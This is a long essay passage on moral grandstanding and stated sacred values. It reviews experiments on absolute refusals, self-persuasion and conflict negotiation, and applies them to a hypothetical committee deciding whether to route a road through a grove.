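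In *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression* (2021), Tosi and Warmke argue that grandstanding makes people less likely to challenge popular views and less free to try out unorthodox ideas. It also makes it harder to change one's mind without losing standing. (The standing lost by backing down in public is called an audience cost, and speakers sometimes risk it deliberately to make a commitment believable.) In the grove committee, a member with a conditional claim who has spoken last in such a contest may keep refusing a compromise they would have accepted the day before.

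Survey evidence partly supports this. *Moral Grandstanding in Public Discourse* (Joshua Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2019) reports six studies, including a survey of 2,519 people, 1,776 of whom answered again later. People who said they used moral talk to gain status scored higher on status-seeking personality traits and reported more moral and political conflict. The link with conflict remained after the researchers accounted for other personality traits and continued over a month, according to a summary by the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman. *Moral grandstanding and political polarization* (Grubbs and colleagues, 2020) reports surveys of 981 students and 1,063 other American adults, in which those who grandstand for prestige tended to hold more extreme political views.

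More recent research by Jungkunz, described in PsyPost's *Young men use moral outrage to claim status in political debates*, is consistent with this. People with radical views on either side were more prone to grandstanding than moderates, and the party they supported made little difference. Young men were especially drawn to combative grandstanding, but men and women were about equally likely to use moral talk to build a reputation within their own group.

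None of this shows that a wish for status makes people take absolute positions. People with extreme views may have more occasions to show off, and those who enjoy conflict may seek status by whatever means they find. The participants also reported their own conflicts and online behaviour, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, according to The Psychologist. A questionnaire about someone's usual motives is weak evidence of why that person made a particular claim. Warmke told the Prindle Institute that grandstanding can be very difficult to identify.

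### The case for signalling virtue

Some philosophers think the complaint about virtue signalling is mistaken, or at least overdone. In *Virtue signalling is virtuous* (2020), Neil Levy argues that showing others which norms we are committed to is a proper function of moral talk. He also thinks it gives listeners evidence, since many people's confidence that something is wrong is a reason to take that view seriously. In *Virtue Signaling and Moral Progress* (2021), Evan Westra adds that public moral talk can help a better norm spread by changing what people expect of one another, even if some speakers mostly want admiration.

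The experiments give Levy and Westra some support. Moss and colleagues note that the most convincing way to appear tolerant or committed is to be so, and that a judgment which protects someone's reputation may still be sincere. Their fifth study doesn't suggest that people change their moral views for any passing audience. As for usefulness, participants in one of Huppert and colleagues' experiments thought that "lying is never okay" did much more to encourage good behaviour in society than "lying is sometimes okay". The researchers measured people's beliefs about the effect of such statements, but not the effect itself.

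The evidence gives less support to the idea that absolute statements are informative. In the university laboratory, at least two-thirds of those who would have said "never" in public didn't believe it. Jensen and colleagues' observers greatly overestimated how much a player's refusal to look revealed. Levy's point about numbers also works best when speakers form their views independently. If ten residents call the grove priceless after each has heard the one before, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten letters written separately. Ramping up would lead ten people who only dislike the noise to say the same thing.

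Both sides can be right about different things. A public declaration may do good in a campaign to protect old woodland, where the aim is to persuade and set an example. But a committee deciding whether to grant special protection needs to tell speakers apart. Whether or not the speakers are sincere, this is harder when an audience rewards them all for the same words.

A chair who suspects grandstanding has reasons not to call it out. *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* proposes a default rule that people should respond to what a speaker has claimed and not conclude that the speaker is grandstanding. Grubbs gives a practical reason in Scientific American's *Are You a Moral Grandstander?*, which is that the same outward behaviour can come from "vastly different motives". A false accusation would also do the most harm to a person with a real sacred value, who may sound exactly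 like someone performing for an audience.

### What a chair can do about the audience

A better approach is to change who hears the claims. The chair can ask each member for a private statement before the first public discussion, so that nobody has an earlier speaker to outdo. The listener should have no stake in the road. Allies should not be present because they reward firmness, but an audience of opponents is no better. Moss and colleagues' participants wanted to seem tolerant in front of people who disagreed with them, and someone with a sincere claim might understate it for the same reason.

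The statement also has to stay private afterwards. A member who expects to read it in the local paper will shape it for the neighbours. If it remains confidential, the member can tell the neighbours anything and still give the chair an accurate answer, much as a secret ballot lets people vote against the candidate whose poster is in their window. Where the law requires an open record, the committee may be able to publish the number of absolute claims and the reasons for them without the names.

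The wording of the question also matters. A form that offers only "sacred" and "negotiable" recreates the choice that hurt the more candid candidate in Huppert and colleagues' study. The form could let members leave the question blank, or say that they would give up the grove only in exceptional circumstances. In the money experiments, partners who said "rarely" earned nearly as much trust as those who said "never", so members should be fairly willing to choose the milder answer if it is true. But phrasing can undo this. When Huppert and colleagues tested the statement that lying is "sometimes okay" but only in really exceptional circumstances, people still rated it below a flat "never". The form should therefore start with the commitment and then ask for exceptions. It could also ask which outcomes the member would rule out under any deal, in line with the limit Jensen and colleagues found.

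No study here has tested private statements in a real dispute, and the only direct test of an audience, Moss and colleagues' fifth study, found no effect. Privacy also has a cost, because it removes the hypocrisy penalty that onlookers would impose on a claimant who later sells. It is cheap to try, but it can't replace a change in the decision rule. In the grove example, this is what an ordinary objector gains from a false absolute claim, if a loss of 5 units is at stake and the neighbours' admiration is worth 2:

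| | Neighbours hear the claim | Claim stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Free veto | 7 | 5 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 0 |

Making statements private while keeping a free veto removes less than a third of the reward for taking an absolute position. Only combining private statements with majority voting removes all of it, but then the one in ten objectors who hold a sacred value are always outvoted.

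## How often stated absolutes bend

The grove example assumes that one objector in ten holds a sacred value, but a real committee doesn't know the proportion. A chair who hears "never, at any price" needs an initial estimate of the share of such claims that would survive a test. A claim can fail because the speaker is posturing, or because they are honest but have never tried to think of an exception. Someone who has thought about it carefully may still yield because holding out would mean giving up too much. A single figure for how many absolutes bend would combine all these people.

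People often give absolute answers even when they gain nothing by it. In 1996 Lim and Baron gave students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States a list of 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each action, students could say that they did not oppose it, that it should be allowed only if the benefits were great enough, or that it should not be allowed under any circumstances. They chose the absolute answer 54.5% of the time, and only nine students never chose it. For logging untouched old-growth forest, 67% of the students in Malaysia, 51% in Singapore and 57% in the United States chose it. If these students are any guide, about half the people a committee asks about logging old-growth forest may give an absolute answer even when they have no reason to exaggerate.

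### Posturing

Lim and Baron tested for posturing by asking whether it is all right, in public discussions, to exaggerate how strongly one opposes an action. If absolute answers were mostly posturing, the people who gave them should have been much more likely to approve of exaggeration. The difference was small. Students approved in 50% of the cases where they had given the absolute answer and 43% of the cases where they were merely opposed. For nine of the 20 actions, approval was higher in the merely opposed cases. Among the Malaysians, who were the most tolerant of exaggeration, the figures were 66% and 65%. Baron and Spranca had already concluded from a different analysis, in the first experiment of *Protected Values*, that posturing could not be the whole explanation.

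Lim and Baron suggest that people who see their opposition as a moral duty may feel less bound by the rules of fair persuasion. A woman who would chain herself to an oak to save it might also tell a committee that the tree is 500 years old when she knows it is 200. Her exaggeration would not show that she would give up the tree for a large enough benefit.

These results don't carry over easily to a committee. The students said whether exaggeration was acceptable, not whether they had exaggerated, and they had nothing to gain from their answers. People overstate more when an audience rewards firmness, as Huppert and colleagues' laboratory participants did when trying to win the public's trust. Baron and Leshner likewise think "nonnegotiable" demands in a negotiation may give way more easily than the answers in their experiments, because negotiators almost expect each other to exaggerate at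 the start. So posturing could explain much more of what people tell a committee than of what they tell researchers, where it seems to explain little.

### Exceptions people had not considered

Baron and Leshner suspected that many absolute answers are hasty. Someone may agree that no benefit is worth the loss of a pristine rainforest without considering a cure for malaria. In the first of seven experiments, Leshner interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 actions, and they called 57% of these unacceptable however great the benefits. She then asked them to try to think of a benefit that would justify each action they had ruled out, and invited them to change their answers.

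For about half of their absolute answers, the students could think of a benefit that would justify an exception, but they usually kept the answer anyway. They changed it for only 23% of these counterexamples, or 10% of all the absolute answers. Felling an old-growth forest was one of the cases where an exception was easier to imagine. Of the 58% of students who ruled it out absolutely, 69% could then think of one.

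Answers changed more in a later online experiment that Baron and Leshner ran with 63 people. They asked some participants to write down possible exceptions for half of the eight issues and then answer all the questions again. Absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the issues participants had thought about, but stayed almost level, at 46% and 47%, on the others. Admitting an exception on one issue, such as forests, evidently did not prompt people to look for exceptions on others. In total, the participants asked for exceptions reconsidered 51 absolute answers. They dropped 17, kept 16 despite naming an exception, and kept 18 for which they could name none.

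When politely asked for counterexamples, people gave up about a tenth of their absolute answers in one experiment and a third in another. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems too harsh a summary of these experiments, since most people kept their absolute answers.

Participants named 33 exceptions to values they had called absolute. Of these, 20 involved giving up some of a thing to save more of the same thing, such as losing one species to save several. Only nine involved giving it up for something else. Baron and Leshner point out that earlier questions about such trades may have suggested the idea to participants. An objector who would fell the grove to save three others has admitted an exception, but it doesn't help a committee whose road would only shorten a commute.

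Stated absolutes can also be tested with probabilities, because if losing something is infinitely bad, so is any chance of losing it, however small. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several wild species, and the benefits from cheaper farming to a halving of child malnutrition in the poorest countries. For each combination, participants also said whether they would accept the wheat only if there was no harm at all. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain.

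| Chance of harm | Cases where they had ruled out any harm | Cases where they had not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

The people who had ruled out any harm were much more cautious, but they did not treat all risks alike. To check whether they were rounding one in ten million down to zero, Baron and Leshner ran a last experiment that also varied the amount of harm, from one instance to 125. Participants with absolute values responded to the amount as well as the risk, and they accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single instance more than half the time.

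In that experiment, participants who rated the risky policies first accepted 36% of those that conflicted with a value they called absolute, while participants who stated their values first accepted 18%. Baron and Leshner are cautious about this result, but think the second group may have been trying to stay consistent with the values they had already declared. If so, a chair who opens a meeting by asking whether anything is sacred could harden positions that were still flexible.

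Other researchers have also found that the method of asking affects how absolute people seem. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) compared two methods. With the first, people who held protected values paid less attention than others to how much good or harm a choice would do, as in earlier studies. They reasoned more flexibly with the second, which drew attention to the varying amounts at stake instead of asking for a single yes or no. However, in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found that describing the same environmental outcomes as gains or as losses changed the choices of people with few protected values, but not of those with strong ones. People with strong protected values may thus be less easily swayed than others by wording, even if they respond when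 their attention is drawn to the quantities.

### Yielding when holding out is expensive

The participants described so far only had to think harder. In a real dispute, refusing may also mean losing something, and that is when people abandon conditional claims. Tenbrunsel and colleagues tested this in a classroom negotiation with 212 graduate business students. The students bargained in pairs over four groves of sugar pines. One student represented a lumber company that had bought the right to cut the trees, and the other represented a tribe that held the land sacred. Before they met, some pairs wrote essays about the principles at stake and were told to be as passionate as they could. The rest wrote about how they would approach the negotiation.

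If a pair failed to agree, the dispute would go to court. In some pairs, both students believed that they had only a 25% chance of losing there, which gave them a good alternative to a deal. In others, both put their chance of losing at 75%. These are the shares of pairs that reached no agreement:

| | Essay about principles | Essay about approach |
|---|---|---|
| Good alternative to a deal | 21% | 4% |
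| Poor alternative to a deal | 0% | 8% |

The difference between 21% and 4% was statistically significant, but the one between 0% and 8% was not. All these percentages come from small numbers of pairs; judging by the group sizes, 21% was about five pairs and 4% was one. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that people stand on principle when they have little to lose by it. They had expected the essay to affect students with moderate environmental views more than students with strong ones, but found no such difference.

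This is the most direct evidence here for conditional sacredness, but the students were defending values that the researchers had assigned as sacred with the role, not sacred values of their own. The researchers gave the tribe's side to students who leaned towards environmental causes, but caring about the environment is not the same as belonging to a people whose well-being depends on a particular piece of land. Under the scoring sheet, the tribe's representative also lost 800 points for each grove lost and gained 400 for each educational facility the company sponsored, so two facilities made up for one grove. A student who believed nothing could make up for losing a grove would have had to ignore the scoring instructions.

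Giving way under pressure also does not always mean that someone was willing to trade the value for other benefits. For a representative facing a 75% chance of losing all four groves in court, conceding one might have been the best way to protect the other three. Tenbrunsel and colleagues recognise this possibility. In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people imagined being US president and had to choose between cuts to two programmes, each protecting something they had refused to trade off. In 66% of these conflicts, they did not think it immoral to sacrifice either one. In 23%, they said that such choices could always be avoided, about twice as often as for conflicts between ordinary values.

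More recent preregistered experiments support this reading. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that people often refuse to do harm for a benefit when they could avoid harm altogether, but become much more willing to do a greater harm for a greater benefit when every option involves some harm. By the same reasoning, a resident who accepts a narrow road through the grove once the county has threatened a motorway may still refuse any road if the threat disappears, so the concession doesn't prove that the original claim was tactical.

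### Where money hardens a refusal

The participants described so far had little personal connection with what they were asked to give up. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of people whose homes and land were in dispute. The researchers asked 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Everyone opposed the compromises, but only some rejected them no matter how much their people would benefit. These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

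Each person responded to one of three versions of a deal. In the basic version of one experiment with settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third offered no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

The money made absolutists more outraged but other opponents of the deal less hostile. Someone holding out for a better price should welcome a better offer, so the absolutists' reaction is hard to explain as ordinary bargaining. Absolutists did soften when the other side conceded something sacred. Symbolic Israeli concessions roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and symbolic Palestinian concessions cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist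 settlers by three-quarters. Ginges and colleagues take this to mean that sacred values are not infinitely valuable even to people who refuse money for them. But they measured outrage and support for violence, and a less angry opponent may still reject the deal.

*Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes similar offers made to political leaders. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return. When the researchers added substantial American aid, he replied, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He called an apology important, "but only as a beginning", since Palestinians had also lost houses and land. His answer fits the pattern in the surveys, but it is weaker evidence of sincerity than the survey answers because a leader who expects to negotiate has good reason to sound unwilling to compromise.

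Atran and Axelrod also respond to the argument that every sacred value is pseudo-sacred because resources are scarce. They object that a sceptic can always say, after someone refuses a fortune, that the person was holding out for something better, such as eternal glory, but that this explanation predicts nothing. Their example is the Lakota Sioux, an impoverished people who have angrily resisted hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, land that the US government has claimed since 1877. The Sioux say that their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people. Their refusal is better evidence of firmness than a survey answer, because the money was real and they needed it.

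In another of their cases, a refusal bent without anyone raising the offer. In 1951 the new state of Israel badly needed money, but Israel and the World Jewish Congress would not demand direct compensation from Germany for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly declared its contrition. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, then acknowledged the Jews' "immeasurable suffering" in a speech to parliament. Atran and Axelrod call the speech half-hearted, but it was enough to begin a reconciliation, and German reparations followed. The speech had changed what accepting the money meant, so a committee that saw Israel later accept it could have wrongly concluded that the refusal was a bargaining tactic.

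It is less certain how widely the backfire effect holds. In a summary published by Library of Social Science (2018), Atran reports that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, again measured by stated willingness to use violence. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review of research on the will to fight, repeats the warning that trying to buy off devoted adversaries could backfire. Much of this evidence comes from the same circle of researchers, so it would be more convincing if others had found the same effect in a dispute where someone made a real offer.

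*Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a 2021 Israeli study, suggests that information about losses can change some positions in the same conflict. Non-religious Israelis could change their attitudes when they read that continuing the conflict threatened the country's democracy, which they also held dear. The researchers found only partial support for their hypothesis and did not select people who had made absolute claims. Still, the result fits the other evidence that people weigh one deeply held value against another more readily than against money.

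### Selling a signature

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) had 43 adults choose between opposing statements in 62 pairs. Some pairs were trivial, such as preferring Coke or Pepsi, while others concerned belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. Participants could then put any of their choices up for sale for real money, at an asking price between $1 and $100, or refuse to sell. For each choice on sale, they rolled dice to produce a number up to 100. If the number was higher than the asking price, they received that many dollars and had to sign a document stating the opposite of what they had chosen. This method is strategyproof because the asking price affects only whether a sale happens, not how much the seller receives.

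Participants put an average of 58.6% of their choices up for sale, with individuals ranging from 8% to 100%. These choices included soft drinks and pets, so the figure isn't the share of sacred values that people will sell. The values they most often refused to sell concerned the sanctity of human life, especially children's lives. For every pair of options, more people offered to sell their choice than had earlier said they would change it for money. But the earlier question involved a greater commitment, such as disavowing their belief in God for the rest of their lives, while the sale required only a signature.

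The low stakes also limit what the refusals show. Berns and colleagues paid each participant the average across all items, sold and unsold, so a single sale at $50 added only about 80 cents. Someone who gave up that small sum rather than renounce a belief might still renounce it for a year's salary. The researchers argue that a higher limit would have made little difference because few asking prices came close to $100, but those prices are weak evidence about people who declined to name a price at all.

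The refusals were stable. When 28 of the participants answered again 6 to 14 months later, they made the same choice for 96.4% of the values they had refused to sell, a higher rate than for the values they had put on sale. They said they had decided on grounds of right and wrong for 73% of the unsold values, compared with 28% of the others. Brain scans taken before anyone knew about the sale also showed more activity for the unsold values in areas associated with retrieving rules, which fits Baron and Spranca's view that protected values work as rules about actions. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, a 2019 study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, similarly found that participants' sacred values changed little over six months. Absolute answers given in private therefore seem to last, though people might still abandon them for a larger sum.

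### Odds for a claim with real stakes

None of these researchers followed people who had made absolute claims in a real dispute and counted how many gave way. News stories don't show the rate either, because reporters write much more about the grandmother who turned down $26 million than about the neighbours who sold, some of whom may also have said at first that they never would.

The experiments can't simply replace the missing count, because real disputes differ from them in ways that could make claims either less or more sincere. A committee that rewards absolute claims will attract posturing that an anonymous questionnaire does not, but some claimants may be much more attached to the place than a student is to an imaginary forest. The chair should initially consider a family whose ancestors are buried in the grove more likely to be sincere than a commuter who has just learned what a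 veto requires.

In the grove example, a committee that always builds gains 40 + 35(1 − *p*)/*p* units for each sacred value it overrides, where *p* is the share of absolute claimants who are sincere. The gain is 355 units if one claimant in ten is sincere, 110 if one in three is, and 57.5 if two in three are. The chair therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*. Whether it is nearer to one in ten or one in three matters a good deal, but the gain changes much less above one in three.

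An objection may be strong enough to justify stopping the road even if the value behind it isn't absolute. In the example, every objector without a sacred value loses only 5 units, but Baron and Leshner note that people who admit an exception may still require a very large benefit before they would act on it. Suppose an objector would give up the grove for at least 200 units. That person exaggerates by calling it priceless, but the road is worth only 40 units to the other four members, so the committee still shouldn't build it.

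## Whether sincere and tactical absolutism are separable

A chair who doubts that an objector considers the grove beyond price will usually check whether the objector believes what he says. This can expose a man who knows he would lose only 5 units but calls the grove priceless to get a veto. If he has spent a month telling his neighbours that the grove is sacred and now believes it, he would pass any test that only looks for lies. Yet he might never have formed that belief if the committee had not offered a veto.

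### Believing one's own exaggeration

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that because animals evolve to spot deception, they may also evolve to deceive themselves. A deceiver who is unaware of the deception shows no sign of it. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) adds that self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of keeping up a lie and may face milder retribution if found out. An objector who believes his own exaggeration can answer questions about the grove without hesitating or keeping track of a story. If the neighbours later learn that he once tried to sell a similar wood, they may decide that he fooled himself as well as them.

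The theory has to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that some mental processes are separate from others, so a person's conscious attitudes or memories can differ from their unconscious ones.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), accepts the argument when there is an audience to fool, but thinks psychologists apply it too widely. He holds that self-deception requires both an accurate and a distorted representation of the same thing, and that the part of the mind with the accurate one must control what the other part learns. Someone with only a distorted view is merely biased. Pinker also doubts that self-deception would evolve just to motivate people, because a false belief affects every decision that draws on it. An objector who needs courage to speak at a hearing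 would do better to become readier to speak than to overestimate his love of the grove, because the overestimate might also lead him to pay too much for a house beside it.

Pinker's distinction between self-deception and bias matters to a chair because a good enough test might uncover a self-deceived objector's accurate estimate of his loss, whereas a merely biased objector has no such estimate. Pinker's objections don't rule out self-deception at a public hearing, since it has an audience, but a chair would have great difficulty showing that a particular objector held both an accurate estimate and an exaggerated one.

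### Passion that pays

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that sincere emotion can be profitable. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes his example of a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray into the farmer's wheat. A lawsuit would cost more than the wheat is worth, so the neighbour has no reason to fear a farmer who would sue only if it paid. But a farmer who is likely to sue out of anger can deter the neighbour and may never have to sue. Similarly, a woman who would fight the road for years at her own expense might persuade the county to choose another route. Her passion would be useful to her even though she didn't adopt it for that purpose.

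An emotional commitment works only if other people can recognise it. According to Collins, in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, Frank argues that they can because emotions are hard to fake. If people could easily copy emotions, others would stop relying on them as signals and the advantage of copying them would disappear. The economist Thomas Schelling had described how negotiators gain by limiting their own options. In Frank's theory, emotions impose such limits from within. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, call this subjective commitment, as distinct from objective commitment.

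One objection is that people should eventually appear who mimic outrage or guilt but still act purely for gain. A possible reply is that the emotion causes both the visible sign and the behaviour, so people can't easily have one without the other. For example, a blush of guilt is hard to separate from the guilt that prevents cheating. This reply is less convincing for a statement to a committee, because anyone can say "priceless" without feeling anything.

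*Emotions as strategic signals* criticises the game theory behind Frank's account, arguing that he must rely on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximization. This roughly means cooperating with others who will also cooperate, even when cheating would bring a larger payoff. Critics of this idea object that anyone who truly prefers the larger payoff will take it when the time comes, so a person who refuses it must have wanted something else. On their view, the woman fights the road because she cares more about the grove than about the cost of fighting, not because emotion has overcome her preferences.

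### Debaters who persuade themselves

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, used four international debating competitions to study how much arguing changes people's convictions. The organizers assign sides at random, which avoids the problem with comparing campaigners to bystanders: campaigners choose causes they already believe in. The 473 participants came from 58 countries and debated 19 motions, on subjects such as freedom of movement in the European Union and the regulation of technology companies. They had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't look anything up.

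The researchers questioned debaters just before and just after each debate. They asked how likely it was that certain factual statements, each helpful to one side, were true, and that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the other debates taking place at the same time. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. Debaters also chose among nine ways of dividing up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause favoured one side. The table gives the average gap between people assigned to argue for and against the motion.

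| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence that the motion's supporters will win elsewhere | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Donation to the charity that favours the motion | 0.1 of a step | 0.2 of a step |

Fifteen minutes of preparation therefore changed what debaters believed, even though they knew their sides had been assigned at random. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly narrow or widen any of the gaps. The researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the two online tournaments, where the gap before the debate was 6.9 points. Among the online debaters, most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day.

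Donations followed the assigned side much less. The gap before the debate could easily have been due to chance and was smaller than the gap of almost 0.4 steps associated with debaters' own political leanings. After the debate, the effect of the assigned side was statistically significant but still small. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that some online participants were too rushed to pay attention to the charities. At the in-person tournaments, where supervision was stricter, the gap before the debate was nearly 0.3 steps.

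Experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs only about half as much as the others, but shifted their confidence just as much. Adjudicators predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, so the self-persuasion occurred even though people in the debating community know about the tendency. Debaters whose beliefs matched their side received slightly higher speaking scores, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect, but the evidence for this was weak. A simpler explanation for part of the self-persuasion may be that debaters searched unevenly for arguments. Before the debate, participants thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they didn't fully correct for this imbalance.

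At the online tournaments, the researchers also raised the reward for accuracy from €5 to €50 on some answers. The gap in factual beliefs stayed about the same. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Even with the larger prize, debaters' distorted beliefs cost them only about €2 each in expected winnings, so a much larger loss, such as a month's salary, might still lead a debater to give up a convenient belief.

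Overall, the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. They are too small to suggest that an hour of arguing would turn someone who dislikes traffic noise into someone who would never trade away the grove. Nobody asked the debaters to make an absolute claim, either. But an objector who leads a campaign for three years has much more time to look for arguments for their side.

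### When a bargaining position becomes part of an identity

A government can repeat an argument for years and to millions of people. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) describes how Iranian officials called the country's nuclear programme an "inalienable right" and linked the dispute to the nationalization of Iran's oil half a century earlier. This language would have helped in negotiations whether or not the officials believed it. The paper's survey of 75 Iranians is only weak evidence that the public came to agree, because just 8 of them held the programme sacred, and the questions were about how the Iranian people would react to a deal, not how participants themselves would react.

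*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) followed this with a survey of 1,997 Iranians. Some participants answered questions about nuclear energy and others about nuclear weapons. About 14% said Iran should not give up nuclear energy however great the benefits, and 13% said the same about weapons. Participants then considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran, while others threatened more sanctions if Iran refused. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, either addition lowered approval and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Neither addition had this effect among those who held weapons sacred.

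This fits the idea that people had absorbed the official position. The government defended only nuclear energy, and many religious leaders declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. Participants saw nuclear energy, more than weapons, as a religious duty, a source of national value and something Iran needed in order to be treated with respect. The absolute answer was more common inside Iran than among Iranians abroad (15% versus 10%), and in rural provinces than in urban areas such as Tehran (18% versus 13%). People who gave it tended to be more religious and closer to the government.

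These are only correlations. Supporters of the government may have cared about national independence before any official mentioned uranium, and officials may have chosen their language because it already appealed to these supporters. The contrast between energy and weapons is also less certain, because a direct comparison of the two backfire effects was not statistically significant. The study supports the possibility that a tactic can become a conviction, but researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly to show this change.

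Iranian officials have continued to speak in absolutes. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quotes Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the country's Supreme National Security Council, as saying that Iran "will not remove a single atom" of its enriched material. He said this after air strikes in 2025 and during a conflict that began in February 2026 and remains unsettled. Refusing has brought Iran enormous harm, which makes mere posturing less likely. But a government trying to end a war on good terms also has reason to sound immovable, and Rezaei could be speaking tactically while believing what he says.

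The same process could happen on a smaller scale in the grove example. An objector who dislikes noise calls the grove sacred at a meeting, puts a sign in his garden and becomes known as its defender. If he later accepted the road, he might lose friends and think less of himself, so his loss would no longer be only 5 units. The committee's veto could then have created part of the attachment it was meant to protect.

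### How absolutists respond to anger and sadness

If sacred values and ordinary preferences produce different reactions, a chair might try to tell them apart by watching how objectors bargain. In an online experiment, 300 Americans imagined that their own child and another family's child were ill. Each participant divided packages of medicine, water, food and money with a computer-controlled opponent. Beforehand, 44% said they should not give up the medicine no matter how great the benefits. The opponent used the same bargaining strategy with everyone, but showed an angry face to some participants and a sad face to others. The table shows how many of the three medicine packages participants conceded, on average, between their first and last offers.

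| | Angry opponent | Sad opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine was sacred to the participant | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Medicine was not sacred | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Angry opponents won more concessions from people with an ordinary preference, as they often do in business negotiations, but almost none from people who held the medicine sacred. A second experiment, with 72 students, added an opponent with a neutral face. When participants held an item sacred, they conceded more to the sad face than to the neutral one, though the evidence was borderline. They conceded about as much to the angry face as to the neutral one. Sadness therefore seems to have increased concessions more than anger reduced them.

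The reversal is evidence that people who gave the absolute answer didn't just have stronger preferences than everyone else. But it doesn't show how to detect a tactical claim. The participants gained nothing by calling the medicine sacred, so probably few of them, if any, did so tactically. If a chair lost her temper to test objectors, the sincere ones might become less willing to compromise, but a tactical objector could refuse too. And if an objector gave way to someone who looked sad, that wouldn't prove the objector's claim had been false.

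### Sincerity as what a person would do

Even if nobody can untangle a person's motives, it makes sense to ask what the person would do if the incentives changed. A claim is sincere in this counterfactual sense if the speaker would still refuse to trade the value away after the reward for claiming it was gone, and however much the refusal came to cost. The three kinds of claim would respond differently to these changes:

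| | If the reward disappeared | If refusing became more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere claim | The speaker would still refuse any trade | The speaker would still refuse |
| Conditional claim | The speaker would still believe that no trade was acceptable | The speaker would eventually give way |
| Tactical claim | The speaker would have no reason to keep making it | The speaker would drop it once it cost more than it won |

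Suppose the committee replaces its free veto with a majority vote and asks for everyone's views in a confidential survey. The tactical objector no longer gains anything by exaggerating, so he can admit that he mainly dislikes the noise. The conditional objector still writes that the grove is beyond price, because she believes it. Now suppose the committee keeps the veto but requires anyone who uses it to give up 6 units. Both objectors let the road go ahead, because each would lose only 5 units if it were built. An objector with a sacred value gives up the 6 units and blocks it. If the veto required only 3 units, the tactical and conditional objectors would use it too. They might use it even at 6 units if the neighbours were watching and their admiration was worth another 2.

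A committee deciding whether to reprimand someone needs to know whether that person was honest, which it can test by removing the reward. If it is only deciding whether to spare the grove, the strength of the refusal matters more. It can test that by raising the price, without having to decide whether the conditional objector deceived herself.

Under this definition, a sincere claim can still be useful. The woman whose passion persuades the county to move the road is sincere if she would have kept fighting once it was clear she would lose. Someone who loves the grove and enjoys the applause is also sincere if the love alone would be enough to motivate them.

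The self-persuaded objector is harder to classify because the answer depends on when the reward is removed. He would still believe the grove was sacred if the committee abolished the veto today, but he might never have come to believe it if the committee had never offered one. When deciding about the road, the committee should probably consider the first case, because he would suffer the loss however he came to his belief. When designing a procedure for future disputes, it should also consider the second, because rewarding absolute claims may lead more people to make them sincerely.

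### What the definition leaves out

Nobody can observe the same claimant both with and without a reward. Schwardmann and colleagues could compare groups because the organizers had assigned people at random, but a chair with one objector has to guess what that person would have done without the reward. Someone who refuses one offer might also still accept another ten times as large, so a test can only show that a value is worth more to people than what they gave up by refusing.

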